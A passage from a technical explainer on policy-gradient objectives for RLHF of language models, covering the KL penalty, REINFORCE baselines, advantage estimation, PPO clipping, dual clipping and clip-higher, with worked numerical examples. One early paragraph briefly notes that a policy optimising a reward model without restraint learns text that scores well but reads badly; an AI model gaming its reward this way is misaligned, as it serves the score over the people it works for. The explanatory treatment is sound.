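# Policy gradient objectives and advantage estimators for RLHF of language models

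## How a reward score becomes a training gradient

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It first learns these probabilities by imitating a large body of text in pretraining, and then example answers in fine-tuning. RLHF then adjusts them to make the answers people prefer more likely. Developers now use the same algorithms to train models on mathematics and programming, where an automatic check of the answer replaces human judgement.

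Reward scores are difficult to train on because they arrive only once the text is complete. In imitation training, every position has a correct next token, and training makes that token more likely. A score of 7.2 for a 300-token answer does not supply correct tokens or show which of the 300 tokens raised or lowered it. Policy gradient methods turn such scores into changes to the model's parameters.

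### The training loop

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts, describes three steps. First, people compare pairs of summaries. A second network, the reward model, then learns from these comparisons to score summaries. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce summaries with high scores.

Reward scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Under the usual statistical model of preferences, the difference between two answers' scores is the log odds that people prefer the first answer to the second. If the answers score 2 and 1, the model predicts that people prefer the first about 73% of the time, and it predicts the same for scores of 102 and 101. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, which matters for the gradient.

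The reinforcement learning step is itself a loop. The policy, which is the language model under training, receives a batch of prompts and samples a response to each. The reward model scores the responses. A frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model, computes how probable it would have found the same tokens. An optimiser combines the score and the comparison into one gradient step, and the loop starts again with new prompts, often for thousands of batches. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, write the combined reward as

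$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a response scores 2.0 and has a log probability of −40 under the policy and −45 under the reference model. The log ratio is 5, so with $\beta = 0.05$ the penalty is 0.25 and the combined reward is 1.75. This term is called the KL penalty because the log ratio, averaged over responses, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another.

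The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that optimises it without restraint starts to produce text that scores well but reads badly. Rewards based on automatically checked answers are harder to exploit. Lambert notes in *Lecture 3* of a course on RLHF that developers training on such rewards often weaken or drop the penalty.

### One action or many

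Reinforcement learning theory describes an agent that observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. Text generation fits this description in two ways. One treats each token as an action, which makes generating a response a Markov decision process (MDP), a sequence of decisions in which the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next. *From r to Q* (2024) formally defines this version. The other, called a contextual bandit, treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action with one reward.

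| | Token-level framing | Bandit framing |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and all tokens so far | The prompt |
| Action | The next token | The complete response |
| What follows an action | The token joins the text | The episode ends |
| Reward | Usually zero until the last token, then the score | The score |

The "environment" in the token-level column is deterministic, unlike a robot's surroundings. Appending a token to a text has only one possible result, so all the randomness comes from the policy's sampling.

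Researchers disagree about which framing suits RLHF. Ahmadian and colleagues argue for the bandit framing because the reward model scores only complete responses, and partial ones have no true reward to model. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues against the bandit framing because it treats the policy as a distribution over whole sentences. This ignores that a language model writes token by token, and it leaves no room for rewards on individual tokens. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise notes that the bandit framing yields sparse feedback, whereas token-wise rewards can spread credit along the response.

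When the only reward is a single score at the end, the two framings have the same objective and, as derived below, the same expected gradient. The dispute is therefore about how to estimate that gradient. The token-level framing is useful if information about individual tokens is accurate enough to justify the effort of obtaining it.

### Why discounting is normally off

Standard reinforcement learning multiplies a reward that lies $k$ steps in the future by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The return from step $t$ is the discounted sum of everything still to come:

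$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

In tasks that never end, a $\gamma$ below 1 keeps this sum finite. Responses do end, so they don't need a $\gamma$ below 1 for that reason. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models set $\gamma = 1$.

Discounting would also distort the credit. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and one reward at the end, the first token receives about 37% of the score in a 100-token response but about 0.7% in a 500-token response. Even if the two responses were equally good, their first tokens' credit would differ by a factor of more than fifty. Lambert objects in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the score belongs to the whole response and that nothing justifies giving early tokens less of it. With $\gamma = 1$ and no reward before the end, the token-level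 problem in effect becomes a bandit problem, as *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) observes.

The preference for short answers can be useful, though. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used it deliberately on mathematics problems with checkable answers. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, discounting cut the mean response length by 22% for Qwen2.5 7B and 13% for Llama 3 8B, with no significant change in accuracy. The reported settings gave the shortest responses among those that matched the undiscounted run's accuracy in training, so the result is stronger evidence that a good $\gamma$ exists than that it is easy to find. Harsher discounting shortened answers but lowered accuracy.

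Discounting seems better suited to tasks in which a model acts over many turns, calling tools or browsing, and Lambert expects it may become relevant again there. The evidence so far is discouraging. *ProCredit* (2026) calculates that at $\gamma = 0.95$, each extra turn reduces the credit earlier turns receive from later rewards by 5%. In its experiments on agent tasks, discounting led models to take fewer turns, and they lost accuracy mainly on the medium and hard tasks.

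### Deriving the policy gradient

Fix one prompt and drop it from the notation. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward, which is the reward of every possible response weighted by its probability:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)$$

Its gradient with respect to the parameters, treating each response's reward as a fixed number, is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)$$

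Nobody can compute this sum. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{1000}$ possible responses of 200 tokens. Sampling does not help yet either, because $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)$ is not a probability and there is nothing to sample from. The way out is the log-derivative trick. By the chain rule, $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, and therefore $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$. Substituting this puts the probability back in front:

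$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the policy itself, which a batch of samples can estimate. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient splits into one term per token:

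$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Each term multiplies a direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more likely in its context by a weight that sets the size and sign of the step. This is also why the first formula, which treats the whole response as one action, and the second, which treats each token as an action, are equal in expectation.

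The derivation still holds when the environment is unpredictable, for instance when a user or a search engine replies between the model's turns. The probability of the whole exchange then includes factors for those replies. These factors do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient of the log-probability, and training requires no model of how the user or search engine behaves.

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced this family of methods under the name REINFORCE. The update for a parameter is $\alpha\,(r - b)\,e$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $r$ the reward, $b$ a reference score called the baseline, and $e$ the derivative of the log probability. Williams proved that the average update is proportional to the gradient of the expected reward when all parameters share the same learning rate.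 He extended the proof to episodes of many steps with a single reward at the end, as with a scored response.

The same paper reports that REINFORCE's main weakness was especially slow learning over episodes, because the method spreads credit or blame evenly over all past steps. If a 300-token answer goes wrong at token 180, REINFORCE penalizes all 300 tokens equally. The penalty on the correct tokens is offset only on average, over many other responses in which they led to a good result.

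### Why subtract a baseline

The baseline $b$ may be any number that does not depend on the sampled action. It can depend on the state $s$, meaning the prompt and the text so far. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because its contribution averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\big[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] = b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}$$

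$$= b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Probabilities always sum to 1, so raising some must lower others, and a constant weight on all of them adds nothing to the expected gradient. Rewards that arrived before a token was written cannot depend on that token, so they act as a constant weight and cancel for the same reason. The trainer may therefore weight each token by the return from that point on instead of the total return.

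The baseline does change the noise in the gradient estimate. For example, suppose a prompt has two possible one-token replies, A with reward 10 and B with reward 8. A single parameter $\theta$ controls the choice through the logistic function, and the policy currently gives A a probability of 0.8. The derivative of the log probability is then 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B, and the true gradient is 0.32, a modest push towards A. The table gives the estimate from one sampled reply under three baselines.

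| Baseline | Estimate from a sample of A | Estimate from a sample of B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | −6.40 | 0.32 | 3.36 |
| 9.6 (the mean reward) | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 8.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

Without a baseline, a sample of B pushes the policy hard towards B, the worse reply, because its reward of 8 is positive. Only the greater frequency of A corrects this on average. Reducing the standard error to half the size of the gradient takes 441 samples with no baseline and 9 with the mean reward as the baseline. The reward model's arbitrary zero point makes the problem worse. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change which reply people prefer, but it raises the standard deviation without a baseline from 3.36 to about 43, while leaving the second row unchanged.

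Williams described the same effect in a unit with two outputs. If rewards are always positive and the baseline is zero, learning resembles a biased random walk and can settle on the inferior output. With any baseline between the two rewards, every update moves towards the better output. The last row of the table also shows that the mean reward is not the best baseline. The best one is harder to estimate, and according to Williams, early simulations with it gave only a slight gain in speed. The usual choice is therefore the mean or an estimate of it.

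### Value, advantage, bias and variance

The natural baseline has a name. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the return that the policy obtains on average from that state onwards. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the average return after taking action $a$ there and following the policy from then on. Their difference is the advantage:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

In the example, the prompt's value is 9.6, A's advantage is 0.4, and B's is −1.6. A positive advantage raises an action's probability, and a negative one lowers it.

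In the token-level framing, the advantage can identify the token that caused an error. Appending a token has a deterministic result, so without discounting, a token's advantage is its immediate reward plus the change in value from appending it. Suppose a math answer earns 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and the policy solves the problem 60% of the time, so the value starts at 0.6. A good first step raises the value to 0.7, an arithmetic slip lowers it to 0.1, and the final answer is wrong and earns 0. The three steps have advantages of 0.1, −0.6 and −0.1, which add up to −0.6, the reward minus the starting value. A method with a single advantage per response would assign that −0.6 to every step, including the good one.

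Nobody knows the true values, so every practical method estimates them. An estimator's bias is the gap between its average and the true value, and its variance is the scatter of individual estimates around that average. Using more samples reduces the variance but not the bias. The actual reward minus a valid baseline has no bias, but it has high variance because it reflects every random choice made after the token. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative, in which a trained network predicts the value of the text one token later and this prediction stands in for the rest of the response. This removes much of the variance but introduces the network's prediction errors.

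The right balance between bias and variance depends on how high the variance is to begin with. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that it is modest in RLHF, because a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, and that reducing it further is not worth the added bias.

### Reusing a batch: the probability ratio

The policy gradient is an average over responses from the current policy. Generating responses is slow, so trainers like to take several gradient steps on each batch; Lambert gives one to four as common practice. After the first step the policy has changed, and the batch comes from a policy that no longer exists. Importance sampling corrects for this. To average a quantity $f$ over a distribution $p$ using samples from another distribution $q$, weight each sample by how much more likely $p$ makes it:

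$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[f] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\frac{p}{q}\,f\Big]$$

For language models the weight is the probability ratio, a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose replies A and B have rewards of 10 and 8, and an update raises the probability of A from 0.8 to 0.84. The ratio is 0.84/0.8 = 1.05 for A and 0.16/0.2 = 0.8 for B. Weighting the old samples by these ratios gives an expected reward of 0.8 × 1.05 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 8 = 9.68, the same as computing it directly from the new policy. The denominator comes from the sampling policy, which trainers refresh with every batch. The reference model, which is easy to confuse with the sampling policy, stays frozen throughout training and is used for the KL penalty.

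A trainer can then maximise the average of $\rho_t A_t$ over the stored batch. This average is a surrogate objective, which stands in for the expected reward and needs no new samples. At the first step every ratio equals 1, and the surrogate's gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. As the policy changes, the correction becomes fragile. A token whose probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.05 has a ratio of 50, and one sample of it that happens to score well can dominate the batch. Ratios also compound across a response. If each of 200 tokens has a ratio of 1.05, the ratio of the whole response is about 17,000. Many algorithms therefore weight each token by its own ratio alone. This approximation ignores how the probability of the preceding text has changed, and it holds only while the two policies stay close.

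An RLHF algorithm needs a way to limit each policy update and a way to estimate the advantage. PPO (proximal policy optimization), for example, limits the update by clipping the ratio of new to old token probabilities to a narrow band around 1. To estimate the advantage, algorithms use either a trained value model or a comparison with other responses to the same prompt.

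## The clipped surrogate objective of PPO

The surrogate objective, the average of $\rho_t A_t$ over a stored batch, contains no brake: it keeps rising as the ratio of a well-rewarded token grows. PPO adds the brake by replacing each token's term with the smaller of two quantities:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\min(\rho_t A_t,\ \bar\rho_t A_t)\big], \qquad \bar\rho_t = \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)$$

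The clip function leaves a ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ unchanged and replaces any other ratio with the nearer bound. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a ratio of 1.1 stays at 1.1 and a ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.2.

### From trust regions to clipping

The idea comes from work on simulated robots and video games. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a lower bound on the return $J$ of a new policy $\pi$. The bound needs only the surrogate's estimate $L_{\text{old}}(\pi)$ of that return and the KL divergence from the old policy in the state where it is largest:

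$$J(\pi) \ \ge\ L_{\text{old}}(\pi) - C\,\max_s D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma\,\max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Before the update, the divergence is zero and the two sides are equal. Any update that raises the right-hand side therefore raises the true return by at least as much, so repeating such updates never makes the policy worse.

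The guarantee is too conservative to use directly. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest advantage of 1, $C$ is 39,600, so the surrogate has to improve by almost 40 to offset a divergence of 0.001. Schulman and colleagues replaced the penalty with a limit. Their method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), maximises the surrogate while keeping the average divergence below a chosen $\delta$. The trust region is the set of policies within this limit. TRPO permits useful step sizes but loses the guarantee, which depended on the largest divergence at any state, not the average.

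At $\gamma = 1$, the usual setting for language models, $C$ is not finite. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the bound for verifiable rewards in the bandit framing, which avoids the discounted sum over steps. The divergence is then between distributions over complete responses.

TRPO enforces its limit by approximating the objective linearly and the divergence quadratically, and solving the result with the conjugate gradient algorithm. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) objected that this is complicated and does not work with dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network in training) or with a policy and value model that share parameters. Clipping needs only ordinary gradient steps. The paper also tested another replacement for TRPO, a KL penalty with an adjustable strength. The trainer halves the strength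 when the measured divergence falls below the target divided by 1.5 and doubles it when the divergence exceeds 1.5 times the target. This penalty measures distance from the policy that sampled the batch, unlike the KL penalty in RLHF rewards.

Early RLHF work used PPO's clipped objective. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, used PPO with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for models of every size. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) gives settings typical of the period: $\varepsilon = 0.2$, batches of 512 responses in minibatches of 32, and four passes over each batch. If each minibatch produces one gradient step, the policy is updated 64 times before it samples again.

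### The four cases

When the probability ratio is between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, the two terms of the minimum are equal, and PPO takes an ordinary policy gradient step. Outside this range, whether clipping removes the gradient depends on the sign of the advantage. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token |
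|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No gradient |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Gradient raises its probability |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No gradient |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Gradient lowers its probability |

When the clipped term is the smaller of the two, the token contributes a constant such as 1.2, whose gradient with respect to the parameters is zero. This happens only when the policy has already made a good token much more likely or a bad one much less likely.

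In the other two rows the token has moved the wrong way, which can happen because all tokens share the same parameters. Suppose "however" has a positive advantage in one response and negative advantages in ten similar ones. The combined step lowers its probability in all of them, including the response where it helped. Clipping without the minimum would fix that token's term at $0.8A_t$ and remove its gradient, even though a good token had fallen to half its former probability. The minimum keeps the gradient, so later steps can correct the error. The gradient of $\rho_t A_t$ is $\rho_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, so the correction is proportional to $\rho_t$. Compared with its size at $\rho_t = 1$, it is half as large for the good token at 0.5 and one and a half times as large for the bad token at 1.5.

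The clipped objective takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, so it can never exceed the unclipped objective. Schulman and colleagues therefore call it a pessimistic bound. It is a lower bound on the surrogate, not on the true expected reward, so TRPO's guarantee of improvement does not apply to it.

### What clipping leaves unrestrained

On the first gradient step after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect, however large the step. Lambert points out in *Lecture 4* of the course on RLHF that if training makes only one pass over each batch, without splitting it into minibatches, clipping never has an effect and PPO reduces to the ordinary policy gradient with a value model. With minibatches, clipping can take effect from the second minibatch onwards, even in a single pass.

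Later steps can overshoot too, because clipping depends on the ratio before a step, not after it. A good token whose ratio is 1.19 still receives its full gradient, and one large step may raise the ratio to 1.6. The token's gradient is then zero, which stops it from raising the ratio further but does not bring the ratio back towards 1.2. Gradients from other tokens can still raise it. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) cites earlier research by Ilyas and colleagues, which found that auxiliary optimisations, not the clip, kept PPO's policies within the trust region. The ratio also describes only the sampled token, so it is a poor measure of how far the whole distribution has moved.

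For bad tokens that have become more likely, the objective has no lower limit. With $A = -1$ and a ratio of 10, the minimum is −10, and the gradient has ten times its normal weight. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, met this problem while training an agent for the video game *Honor of Kings*. Their training data came from many different policies, some far from the current one, so very large ratios occurred. Their remedy, dual clipping, adds a floor for negative advantages (with $\bar\rho_t$ again the clipped ratio):

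$$\max\big(\min(\rho_t A_t,\ \bar\rho_t A_t),\ c\,A_t\big), \qquad A_t < 0,\ c > 1$$

With $c = 3$, the value they used, the example becomes max(−10, −3) = −3. This is again a constant, so the gradient drops from ten times its normal weight to zero, not to three times. A bad token gets a strong push down at a ratio of 2.9 but none at 3.1. Dual clipping thus protects the update from extreme samples by ignoring them, so a bad token that has become ten times as likely can only be corrected in a later batch.

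The agent won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches, but the ablations did not include a run without dual clipping, so its contribution is unknown. Dual clipping looks less favourable in a comparison on language models. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on tasks with verifiable rewards using GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which keeps PPO's clipped objective but gives every token in a response the same advantage, based on a comparison with other responses to the same prompt. Correct steps in a failed response therefore get a negative advantage, and if they are becoming more likely for other reasons, they repeatedly fall into the unbounded case. The paper links this to a collapse in entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy settled at about 0.036 nats under GRPO and stayed below 0.07 with dual clipping,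 but settled at about 0.39 when the ratio was bounded on both sides for both signs of the advantage. Dual clipping may have helped so little because a cap of 3 still lets tokens with ratios between 1.2 and 3 contribute gradient. However, the better method also changed how tokens with a positive advantage were treated, so the experiment does not show that the unbounded case caused the collapse.

### How often clipping acts, and what happens without it

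Trainers monitor the clip fraction, the share of tokens affected by clipping, but its definition varies. *DCPO* (2025) counts only tokens that clipping excludes from the update. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, counts every ratio outside the band, whatever the sign of the advantage. For the four cases above, the textbook's definition gives a clip fraction of 100% and DCPO's gives 50%.

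Measured clipping rates are low. With learned reward models, Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average across all their datasets and models (Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B). Later measurements come mostly from mathematics with verifiable rewards. *DCPO* also reports a low overall clipping rate. Under GRPO, the rate rose during training for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and fell for models with 7 and 14 billion.

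A token that the old policy gave a probability of 0.9 can reach a ratio of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so the upper bound of 1.2 never affects it. Only tokens with an old probability below 1/1.2, or about 0.83, can exceed that bound, and most tokens in a response have a higher probability than that. A token with an old probability of 0.01 reaches the bound when its probability rises to 0.012.

Clipping therefore mainly affects unlikely tokens, some of which are important. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) listed the 50 tokens that clipping blocked most often in well-scored responses, using GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base with bounds of 0.8 and 1.28. Many are routine, such as "the", "1" and "+". Others, including "Wait", "Instead", "Since" and "If", often begin a new step in an argument. Lambert warns that removing the gradient from rare but important tokens can keep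 a model from learning to use them more. Several later methods address this problem by raising the upper bound.

Training can be efficient without a low clip fraction. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The method clipped about 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did and still trained more efficiently. By Lambert's rule of thumb, a clip fraction of 0% means clipping never takes effect, and one above 50% means the policy is changing too fast.

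Experiments that remove clipping give opposite results in robotics and in RLHF. Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping averaged 0.82 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, 0.76 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and 0.70 with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. The best KL penalty averaged 0.74, and the objective with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39. A single task, a running half-cheetah, made that last average negative, so it overstates the typical harm.

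In RLHF, by contrast, Ahmadian and colleagues found that removing clipping for both the policy and the value model barely changed the reward curves for Llama-7B on a dialogue dataset. Removing the probability ratio as well, which leaves the plain policy gradient, if anything improved the results slightly.

The two findings are compatible. Robotics policies start from random parameters and often take hundreds of steps per batch. The standard configuration that Colletti and Holzinger used takes 320. The language models in the ablation started from a fine-tuned policy and changed little between batches, so clipping rarely had any effect. The ablation justifies dropping the clip when a trainer samples fresh responses for nearly every update. It is weak evidence about training that reuses batches heavily or learns from old responses, where ratios have more time to drift.

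### Clipping as a penalty on individual tokens

Researchers have long treated clipping and KL penalties as rival methods. Colletti and Holzinger proved that a KL penalty whose strength varies from sample to sample has exactly the same gradient as the clipped objective. For a language model, a sample is one token. The penalised objective for a token is

$$\rho_t A_t + \beta_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

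and its gradient is $(\rho_t A_t + \beta_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta$. Setting $\beta_t = 0$ gives the ordinary gradient. Setting $\beta_t = -\rho_t A_t$ gives zero. The clipped objective matches the first choice wherever its gradient survives and the second in the two blocked cases. For the blocked good token at a ratio of 1.5, $\beta_t$ is −1.5, and for the blocked bad token at 0.5 it is +0.5.

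The proof relies on three conditions. The trainer computes $\beta_t$ from the current ratio but treats it as a constant when differentiating. The penalty uses the log probability of the sampled token rather than the divergence between full distributions. No ratio lies exactly on a clipping bound, where the clipped objective is not differentiable.

The identity is exact under these conditions, but it requires a negative penalty strength for the good token, whereas an ordinary KL penalty has a positive one. The theorem only rewrites the gradient of clipping and does not prove that clipping keeps the divergence small.

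The experiments used simulated control tasks, not language models. On Ant, a four-legged robot, clipping and the matching penalty both ended with a return of 2,193. Penalties that applied a single strength to all samples reached 16 when the strength was fixed and 159 when it was adaptive. The theorem implies the exact match, so the match mainly confirms that the code is correct. Colletti and Holzinger argue that the other two penalties did worse because a single strength high enough to restrain a few runaway samples also holds back all the rest. However, those two runs also computed the divergence using the full action distribution instead of the sampled action, so the comparison changed two things at once. On the easier tasks, the single-strength penalties did about as well as clipping.

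The new form is most useful for designing alternatives. For the good token at 1.5, a $\beta_t$ of −2 would give a net weight of −0.5 and pull the token back towards the band, which clipping cannot do. Truly PPO, an earlier robotics method, adds a rollback of this kind. Colletti and Holzinger also suggest strengths that change gradually at the bounds or depend on a token's position in the response, but they don't test either.

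### A convergence guarantee and its conditions

TRPO's bound assumes exact advantages, but PPO has to estimate them, usually with a value model (also called a critic) that trains alongside the policy. Errors in the value model distort the policy's updates, and each policy update changes the values that the value model has to predict. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu et al., 2026) analyses the training of the policy and value model together, including clipping and repeated use of each batch.

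They bound the averages, over $T$ updates, of the squared gradient of the true expected reward and the squared distance between the value model's parameters and the best ones for the current policy. With suitable schedules for the step sizes, batch size and permitted KL divergence, both bounds shrink in proportion to $T^{-2/5}$. Halving them takes about 5.7 times as many updates and, because the batches must grow too, about 11 times as many fresh samples. A small gradient means that small changes to the policy no longer help much, but the policy can still be far from the best.

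The theorem requires a smooth objective and limited gradient noise, along with several conditions that are harder to meet in language-model training.

| Condition | Difficulty for language models |
|---|---|
| The average KL divergence from the sampling policy stays below a budget $\kappa$ at every step | Clipping alone does not ensure this; the trainer must monitor the divergence and stop in time |
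| Every relevant action keeps a minimum probability | With 100,000 tokens, the minimum for all of them can be at most 0.00001 |
| Advantages are bounded, and the trainer does not normalise them | Many implementations normalise advantages within each batch |
| The value model can represent the true values, and its loss has a well-behaved minimum | Nobody can readily verify this for a large network |
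| The possible responses form a finite set that is small relative to the batch, or the value model is a table with one entry per state | The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length |

The resulting bounds can be loose because one error term contains the square of the largest possible ratio. If only the minimum probability limits the ratio, that square is at least $10^{10}$ for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Su and colleagues state that their guarantees do not cover unrestricted PPO with neural networks.

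In the analysis by Su and colleagues, the error from clipping enters the bound as a multiple of $\kappa\,(1 + 1/\varepsilon)^2$. At a fixed $\kappa$, narrowing $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the factor $(1 + 1/\varepsilon)^2$ from 36 to 121. A narrow band can be less cautious than it looks, because it can block more tokens and so move the update further from the true gradient. Su and colleagues caution that the bound is an upper limit and that the actual error need not follow it.

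Their small experiment on an eight-step task also links clipping to how much each batch is reused. Clipping never took effect with 16 updates per batch, but it did with 64. At 64 updates, the measured interaction between value errors and clipping was about five times as large with a slow-learning value model as with a fast one.

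## Different upper and lower bounds on the probability ratio

PPO's usual upper bound of 1.2 on the probability ratio restricts rare tokens but not common ones. A token with probability 0.01 may rise only to 0.012, while the limit for a token with probability 0.9 is 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1. If every batch raised the rare token exactly to its limit, going from 0.01 to 0.5 would still take 22 batches.

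*DAPO* (2025), a ByteDance and Tsinghua University paper on training a model for competition mathematics, links this difference to a loss of exploration, because an unlikely token that led to a correct answer gains almost no probability. In its experiments, the tokens whose ratio hit the upper bound had a mean probability below 0.2.

### Clip-higher

The remedy in *DAPO*, called clip-higher, gives the band separate widths above and below 1:

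$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_t\big), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{low}} = 0.2,\quad \varepsilon_{\text{high}} = 0.28$$

The upper bound limits only tokens with a positive advantage, so raising it lets their probabilities increase more per batch without changing how tokens with a negative advantage are treated. The effect on any one update is small: a token with probability 0.01 can now reach 0.0128. Reaching 0.5 takes 16 batches instead of 22. *DAPO* keeps the lower width at 0.2 because a wider one would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero, and the policy would then stop sampling them.

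The ablation trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics with a verifiable reward and tested it on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition, averaging over 32 attempts at each problem. Plain GRPO scored 30. Ignoring answers that ran past the length limit raised the score to 36, adding clip-higher raised it to 38, and three further changes raised it to 50. The ablation is weak evidence that clip-higher itself helps, because its two-point gain is about 0.6 of a problem and the table gives only one score per configuration, without the spread across training runs.

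The result was clearer on programming tasks. *Learning on the Job* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on Codeforces problems, again with a verifiable reward. Test accuracy was poor with both widths at 0.2 and improved greatly when the upper width rose to 0.28. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, tested common techniques one at a time on mathematics. They found that clip-higher improved exploration in models that had already had alignment training, and that a small model performed better as the upper bound increased.

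### How each bound moves entropy

The case for clip-higher rests on entropy, the spread of the policy's choices. Its formula is

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain, 0.33 nats when two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.69 when they are equally likely. Trainers report the average over all positions in the responses. When this average falls close to zero (entropy collapse), the responses to a prompt become nearly identical and the policy stops discovering new solutions.

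Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the two bounds have opposite effects on entropy. They start with purely random rewards. In this case, increases and decreases in token probabilities cancel on average, and to a first approximation an update without clipping leaves entropy unchanged.

Clipping upsets this balance. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each. The likely token's ratio can't exceed the upper bound, but a rare token's can. When it does, the bound removes updates that would raise the token's probability further but keeps those that would lower it, so the probability tends to fall back and entropy falls. The lower bound mainly affects rare tokens whose probability has dropped. It removes updates that would lower their probability further and keeps those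 that would raise it, so entropy rises.

For one idealised type of update, the change in entropy under random rewards is proportional to

$$p_{\text{low}}\big(\mathbb{E}[-\log\pi \mid \text{low}] - H\big)\ -\ p_{\text{high}}\big(\mathbb{E}[-\log\pi \mid \text{high}] - H\big)$$

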